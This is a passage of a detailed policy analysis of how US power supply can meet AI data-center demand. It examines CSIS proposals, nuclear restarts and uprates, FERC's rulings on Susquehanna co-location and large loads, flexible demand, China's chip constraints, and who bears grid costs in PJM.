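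CSIS expected no further restarts, because the other closed reactors were too far into decommissioning. Operators can also get more power from working reactors by upgrading their equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, put the potential at more than 3 GW. Constellation and Google have since agreed on $4.3 billion of upgrades that will add 890 MW, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is about $4,800 per kilowatt, compared with the $8,300 McGeady cited for a large new reactor. Together, the restarts and 3 GW of upgrades would cover about 6 percent of CSIS's highest demand forecast.

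Large new reactors would add much more power, but CSIS expected none before the early 2030s. At $8,300 per kilowatt, each would cost about $9 billion. The last two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $32 billion, including $18 billion in overruns. McGeady doubted that any single company would take that risk. CSIS didn't expect the small reactors that Google and Amazon were backing to contribute significantly until the mid-2030s.

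### The dispute over Susquehanna

With new plants years away, data-center companies tried to connect directly to reactors already running. Placing a data center beside the plant that supplies it is called co-location. Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania can produce 2,520 MW. In March 2024, Talen announced the sale to Amazon of a 960 MW data-center campus beside the plant, along with a long-term power agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024).

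Susquehanna already had permission to send 300 MW straight to the campus. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW, the most the plant could divert without grid upgrades. The new agreement stated that the campus was not part of the load the grid serves. If a reactor stopped, protective equipment would cut the campus off so it could not draw power from other plants.

Two utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected that the campus would depend on the grid without paying for it. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), they estimated that this would cost other customers up to $140 million a year. Susquehanna replied that this was the amount the local utility would have earned by serving the campus, so other customers would not have to make it up. But it also admitted that the campus had drawn grid power for several hours in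 November 2023, when one of the reactors failed. Susquehanna had since added equipment to prevent a repeat.

FERC voted 2–1 to reject the agreement on November 1, 2024, on narrow grounds. A grid operator that departs from the standard connection agreement must show that the plant's particular circumstances require the changes. Many of PJM's terms came from its general guidance on co-location, and other companies wanted similar deals, so FERC found nothing unique to Susquehanna. It did not decide who should pay for the grid.

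The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. He called the decision a step backward for reliability and for national security, because AI needs dependable power. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, replied that the record contained no proof of either danger and that approval would have set a precedent. FERC stood by the rejection in April 2025, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025).

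McGeady and colleagues at CSIS shared the concern about precedent. They wrote that if owners of other nuclear plants in PJM made similar deals, the effect would be like suddenly retiring a large amount of generation. The reactors would keep running, but other customers would lose their output, and nobody would have to replace it. PJM's independent market monitor gave FERC a similar warning and expected prices to rise.

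Experts for Susquehanna argued that a data center adds the same demand wherever it connects, so if Amazon would have built the campus anyway, other customers would have 480 MW less to share in either case. That is true once the data center is running, but a utility can make an ordinary customer wait until there is enough supply. A co-located data center takes its power immediately and leaves the rest of the region to cover the shortage. CSIS's comparison with a plant retirement therefore holds for the years that the data center would otherwise have spent waiting to connect.

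McGeady and colleagues saw no significant policy problem with putting data centers beside new plants. For co-location at existing nuclear plants, they suggested letting the Department of Energy approve projects case by case, perhaps until 2030. One option was to require the companies to commit to building an equal amount of new generation.

Developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of co-located projects, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules unreasonable because they were unclear about how co-location worked and what customers would pay. It ordered PJM to offer four kinds of service. A customer can take full grid service, or an interruptible version while PJM finishes the necessary upgrades. Customers that can limit what they draw from the grid can instead contract for a set amount, either guaranteed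 or interruptible. FERC left the rates for the contract services to a later proceeding.

Whoever buys transmission for a co-located data center must choose one of these services, so a campus can no longer stay outside the system as the Susquehanna agreement proposed. On the loss of supply, CSIS's main worry, FERC asked PJM to report on reliability and its plans to add power plants faster. A newer type of contract addresses that loss more directly. In November 2026 Constellation was offering power from its existing plants along with new capacity from batteries, generators and customers that agree to cut their use, according to Martucci (2026), in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*.

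### Data centers that cut their use at peak

CSIS's claim that every gigawatt of demand needs a matching gigawatt of supply holds only if data centers run at full power during the peak. If they can use less power then, they need less new capacity. Demand is well below its peak for most of the year, so many plants have spare capacity. In its September 2025 report on AI and the grid, CSIS cited a Duke University study by Tyler Norris and coauthors, who estimated that up to 100 GW of flexible data centers, more than CSIS's highest forecast for 2030, could connect with minimal additional generation.

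Data centers might not have to give up much electricity. One that halved its use for 100 hours a year would lose about 0.6 percent of its annual total.

The Duke estimate contradicts the matching claim as a general rule, but it doesn't mean electricity is plentiful everywhere. A site in Northern Virginia still needs lines that can carry its power, and existing plants would have to run more often. If 100 GW of data centers used half that much on average, they would need 438 TWh a year, about 11 percent of current US consumption. CSIS's position had also changed by then. The September report recommended federal support for flexible demand and said planners had previously tried to rely entirely on new generation.

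According to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, utilities and state regulators doubted that data centers would cooperate, noting in comments to FERC that most of the largest ones still expected constant power and had shown little willingness to cut back. Some technology companies, including Meta, acknowledged this. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation added that large customers whose demand changes quickly can destabilize the grid.

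Cost alone doesn't explain the reluctance, since a company willing to rent expensive generators should readily accept a loss of 0.6 percent. But companies that sell computing may have promised their customers uninterrupted service, and on-site power could help them keep that promise. Researchers at Princeton University and the companies Camus and encoord found that data centers could connect to the grid sooner by combining a flexible connection with their own power supply.

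Most grid operators had also given data centers little reason to agree to power interruptions. In July 2026, Majkut and colleagues found that only a few offered quicker or cheaper connections in return. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had such a service, and PJM was still developing its own.

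## Federal policy, competition with China and who pays

The March 2025 papers split federal policy into two periods. Until about 2030, McGeady and colleagues expected states and private companies to choose the power plants, and mainly wanted the federal government to speed up permits. For the years after that, they wanted federal support for reactors and long-distance transmission lines, which can't be built soon enough to relieve the shortage before then.

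### What CSIS proposed

By the time the papers came out, President Trump had declared a national energy emergency and set up a National Energy Dominance Council. McGeady and colleagues wanted the administration to use its emergency powers first in Northern Virginia. Agencies would fast-track gas pipelines, power plants and transmission lines there, and offshore wind farms along the Virginia coast. Federal officials could also approve high-voltage lines that PJM had already selected but states were holding up. A new line can bring power from existing plants in Pennsylvania, so it could help before new plants are finished.

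Congress had already allowed the Department of Energy to buy capacity on a planned transmission line, which helps the developer borrow money, and to sell its share once other customers sign up. CSIS wanted Congress to let the department do the same for nuclear reactors. The department would sign contracts to buy power from 10 GW of new plants, with construction under way by 2030. As each plant neared completion, it would sell its contracts to technology companies or transfer them to utilities. A large reactor takes at least six years to build, so one started in 2029 would produce no power before 2035.

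CSIS did not settle who would pay if the reactors went over budget. It wrote that utility customers would get the power "at no risk of cost overruns", but also that the government should pay market rates and should not insure developers against overruns. That leaves the risk with developers, their lenders and any companies that agree to share it. At the $8,300 per kilowatt McGeady had cited, 10 GW would cost $83 billion. If costs reached 2.3 times the budget, as they did at Vogtle, the overrun would be more than $100 billion. A federal contract on these terms would guarantee a developer a customer but would not cover overruns, and fear of overruns had kept utilities from ordering reactors.

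CSIS also proposed "nuclear computation hubs", sites with room for a 2 GW data center and at least 2 GW of reactors. A state energy office would apply together with a data-center company and a power developer. The winners would get federal loan guarantees, grants for early site work, faster permits and help with transmission costs. Gas, solar or other plants would power the data center until the reactors were ready. The hubs would still need the grid afterward, because shutting down one of two 1 GW reactors for refueling would halve the supply.

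CSIS wanted to redirect what remained of a $10.5 billion federal grid fund to high-voltage lines and substations that serve data centers. It said the Energy Department had disbursed $7.6 billion and that $2.4 billion remained, although subtracting the disbursements leaves $2.9 billion. CSIS considered the remaining money far too little and suggested that Congress add more. It also wanted to give the energy secretary broad discretion to approve power lines and pipelines of national importance. One candidate was the Piedmont Reliability Project, a PJM-approved line that faced political opposition in Maryland. When the federal government overrode a state, it would also help pay for the line. States would keep their authority over power plants and retail rates but lose much of their power to block lines.

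### What the administration did

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, set a goal of having ten large reactors, about 10 GW in total, under construction by 2030 and called for 5 GW of upgrades at existing plants. Another order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The construction goal matches CSIS's in size and date, but the purchase contracts CSIS proposed needed authority and money from Congress, which an executive order can't supply.

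The July 23 order on data centers dealt with permits, land and financing. It directed agencies to exempt more data-center projects from environmental review, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Projects that get less than half their money from the federal government would generally be exempt unless an agency had significant control over them. The order also opened federal land, including military bases, to data centers and the plants that power them. Kirti Gupta, a CSIS adviser, noted in the CSIS collection *Experts React* (Girishankar 2025) that the order offered loans, tax breaks and purchase agreements to projects with at least $500 million in private commitments.

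The order did much of what CSIS had asked for on federal land. It revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that required new clean power for data centers on federal sites, a condition CSIS wanted to drop so that developers could use gas. But Biden's order had already told agencies to find such sites, so the idea of using federal land did not start with CSIS. The program wrote its summary to influence the officials drafting the AI action plan, but that doesn't show that it did.

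The administration's approach to Northern Virginia differed more. The July order covered the whole country, and its exemptions from federal review could do little for transmission lines that states were delaying. Trump's emergency declaration also excluded wind and solar from its definition of energy, so it was a poor basis for speeding up Virginia's offshore wind farms.

Girishankar, who heads the CSIS department that includes the energy program, praised the action plan's ambition but had doubts about how it would be carried out. He wrote that changing tariffs made it harder to get parts and that the country had too few workers to build all the planned data centers, chip factories and power projects at once, problems that faster permits would not solve.

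### The case from competition with China

CSIS argues that leading in AI takes a great deal of computing, which in turn takes a great deal of electricity, and that China builds power plants faster than the United States. McGeady and colleagues counted 27 reactors that China had built in the previous decade and another 23 it had under construction, compared with two built in the United States over the same decade.

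In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from another CSIS program, Maryam Cope takes the argument further, writing that power, "not silicon", now limits how quickly anyone can add AI computing. A country with plenty of electricity can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. US limits on chip exports would then make computing more expensive for China without stopping it, and the American lead would depend on how fast the United States could build and connect power plants.

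The reactor count is good evidence that China can finish large, slow projects, but weaker evidence about electricity supply. At about 1 GW each, 27 reactors add 27 GW in ten years. US developers added more solar capacity than that in 2024, although reactors provide far more of their capacity when demand peaks. CSIS had a domestic precedent for faster construction, since the United States built 43 reactors, totaling 52 GW, between 1982 and 1991.

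CSIS's own survey of other countries suggests that ample electricity may not be enough for AI leadership. In 2024 France exported 89 TWh more electricity than it imported, enough for about fifteen 1 GW data centers at the 70 percent utilization McGeady and Riess assume in *Great Power Competition*. Yet they conclude that power is "likely only a necessary, not sufficient, condition" for France to approach the United States or China in AI. France would also need advanced chips and a stronger technology industry. The United Arab Emirates had gas, solar and new reactors, but US export rules complicated its access to chips. Japan hoped to restart idle reactors, partly to supply data centers.

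In Ireland, data centers have outgrown the grid. Their share of the country's electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 21 percent in 2023, and the grid operator stopped approving new ones around Dublin until 2028. The government then proposed that new data centers provide generation or storage equal to their demand.

### China's shortage of chips

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, is a useful test of the argument because China has plenty of electricity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Horinger had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

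The gap in power is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW, about 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946 MW in Epoch AI's September ranking. Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing. With as much power as Colossus 2 and the kinds of chips it uses now, Horinger would have about 40 percent of the American site's computing, which supports Cope's point that electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. But Huawei would need more than five times as many chips as the site has now.

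Huawei is unlikely to have that many to spare. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly enough to keep them working. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios implies that Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

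Horinger's own expansion also suggests that chips are the limit. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site's power will have roughly doubled, to 351 MW, while its computing will have grown by about three-quarters. To estimate how many chips the buildings hold, Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Empty racks could reflect weak demand or a lack of chips, but they don't suggest a shortage of electricity. One site can't represent all of China, and Chinese companies also use chips from Nvidia and other suppliers.

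American companies can be short of either power or chips, while China is mainly short of chips. More US power plants would allow more American computing, so the case for building them doesn't depend on China's reactors. China would need many more chips to turn its lead in building power plants into a lead in AI.

The strategic argument therefore depends partly on export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest AI data centers. With sales on that scale, China's ability to expand its electricity supply quickly would matter much more.

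### When new demand lowers bills

In CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* (May 2024), McGeady argued that growth in demand could make it easier for everyone to pay for the power lines and plants that the United States builds for AI. He wrote that the aging grid needed an expensive overhaul anyway, and that new customers would spread the cost over more electricity.

Whether that happens depends on what the new customers cost to serve. Suppose a utility spends $100 to supply 100 units of electricity, so each unit costs $1:

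| Case | Total cost | Units sold | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | $100 | 100 | $1.00 |
| 20 new units add $10 | $110 | 120 | $0.92 |
| 20 new units add $30 | $130 | 120 | $1.08 |
| The utility spends $10, but nobody comes | $110 | 100 | $1.10 |

The average falls only if the 20 new units cost less than $1 each to supply, or $20 in total. If they cost $30, the utility can still protect existing customers by charging the new customers $1.50 a unit, which covers the full $30 and keeps everyone else's price at $1.

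McGeady recognized part of this problem. He wrote that utilities were spending about $25 billion a year on transmission and distribution, with 90 percent going to local and reliability projects that added little capacity. Such spending raises the total cost without making room for new customers. He wanted utilities to replace old lines with higher-capacity ones so that revenue from growth could pay for the work.

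Past data support his argument. In most regions, prices have tended to fall in states where electricity use grew, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026). Many grids had spare capacity, so new customers cost little to serve. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. An earlier study by their consulting firm, E3, found that Amazon data centers paid an average of $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the 2026 review. Beer, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies they reviewed use past data and that many show only correlation.

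Conditions may have changed in 2025, when average retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent after inflation. Storrow (2026) reported in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, using Berkeley data, that prices had generally kept pace with inflation in earlier years. Analysts told him that data centers were arriving just as turbines, transformers and other equipment had become more expensive. These higher equipment costs move the grid from the $10 case toward the $30 case.

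### Why PJM is different

In PJM, data centers can raise existing customers' bills even if nothing is built to serve them. The grid operator holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available during peak demand, and the most expensive plant PJM needs sets the price for all of them. If 20 units of new demand raise the auction price from $1 to $1.20, the customers who already used 100 units pay another $20 for the same plants. McGeady's argument about spreading fixed costs doesn't account for this. High prices should eventually attract new plants and bring costs down, but slow permits and turbine shortages delay that.

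PJM's independent market monitor attributed 45 percent of the cost of the summer 2025 auction, or $7.3 billion, to data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025). It attributed about two-thirds of the cost of the previous auction to them. Beer and colleagues attributed about half of the price increase in that earlier auction to growing demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to causes such as plant closures and new market rules. The monitor estimated a share of the total cost and Beer and colleagues a share of the increase, but both found data centers to be a major cause.

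The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*. PJM's market monitor blamed the actual and expected growth of data centers.

CSIS has also cited a much larger increase. In July 2026 Majkut and colleagues wrote that wholesale prices had risen "as much as 267 percent" in areas around data centers. The figure comes from a Bloomberg review of prices at tens of thousands of locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025), and is the largest increase Bloomberg found near data centers. It covers five years, which CSIS did not mention, so it starts in 2020, when the pandemic had depressed demand. It can't show what a typical customer near a data center paid or how much of the rise data centers caused.

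### Abrahams's objection

Leslie Abrahams, the CSIS program's deputy director, criticized the July 2025 order in "Powering Hyperscalers at Ratepayers' Expense". She agreed that electricity was a bottleneck and that permits took too long, but argued that cheap federal land and faster permits would save technology companies money while utilities spread the cost of new infrastructure across all their customers. The order also told agencies to favor AI projects when awarding loans and grants, which left less for projects that could relieve congestion across the grid.

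Abrahams's point about loans and grants is stronger, because the federal government decides where that money goes. A faster permit doesn't by itself raise anyone's bill. Other customers pay for what a data center needs only if state regulators let the utility charge them for it. She complained that the order did nothing to prevent this.

The March 2025 papers had also warned about rising bills, but they proposed a different remedy. McGeady and colleagues thought developers could pay for power plants built for a single data center. They wanted federal money to cover part of the cost of transmission lines, because those serve many customers. This would protect ratepayers by shifting some of the cost to taxpayers, though many people are both. Abrahams wanted developers to pay for both the plants and the lines. By CSIS's figures, they could afford to, since power is a small part of their costs.

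### The question reaches FERC

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal that would have made any customer needing more than 20 MW pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its project required. CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?* summarizes the responses. Supporters said that whoever causes a cost should pay it. Steelmakers replied that technology companies could afford the upgrades but many steel mills could not. State regulators, utilities and technology companies suggested a compromise in which the customer pays first and gets some money back if the upgrades benefit others.

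States and many utilities also objected that the proposal would give FERC power over retail customers. Many commenters wanted a threshold of 50 to 100 MW, so that the rule would not cover midsize factories.

Instead of adopting the proposal as a national rule, FERC gave the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days from June 18, 2026 to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The operators had to address five subjects, including cost shifting, co-location and flexible demand. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested a threshold of 50 MW. The orders themselves did not change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also left out the roughly one third of US demand outside the six regions. FERC kept the original proceeding open for possible action there, the law firm White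 & Case noted.

Majkut and colleagues then compared each operator's existing rules with the five subjects, for a total of 30 criteria. On a conservative reading, the operators plausibly met six. Majkut and colleagues called cost shifting the weakest area, where only PJM and the Southwest Power Pool possibly passed. But they also found that only the Southwest Power Pool had an adequate process for studying power plants near large customers, so that area looks at least as weak.

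A score doesn't show whether households are paying for data centers. Grid operators and FERC can make transmission costs clearer, but state commissions decide how utilities recover those costs from their customers. Many utilities have adopted special rates for large customers. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. Typical terms include long contracts, minimum monthly payments and fees for leaving early, which protect other customers when a data center uses less power than planned or closes.

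Consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC's June order to PJM failed to address who pays for grid upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. In October the Department of Energy pressed PJM to track projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel. The department told FERC that this would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

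The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. Howland reported that the proposals included PJM's plan for joint studies of power plants and large customers, as well as rules on flexible demand, clearer costs and customers that bring their own generating capacity. Other parties had 30 days to comment.
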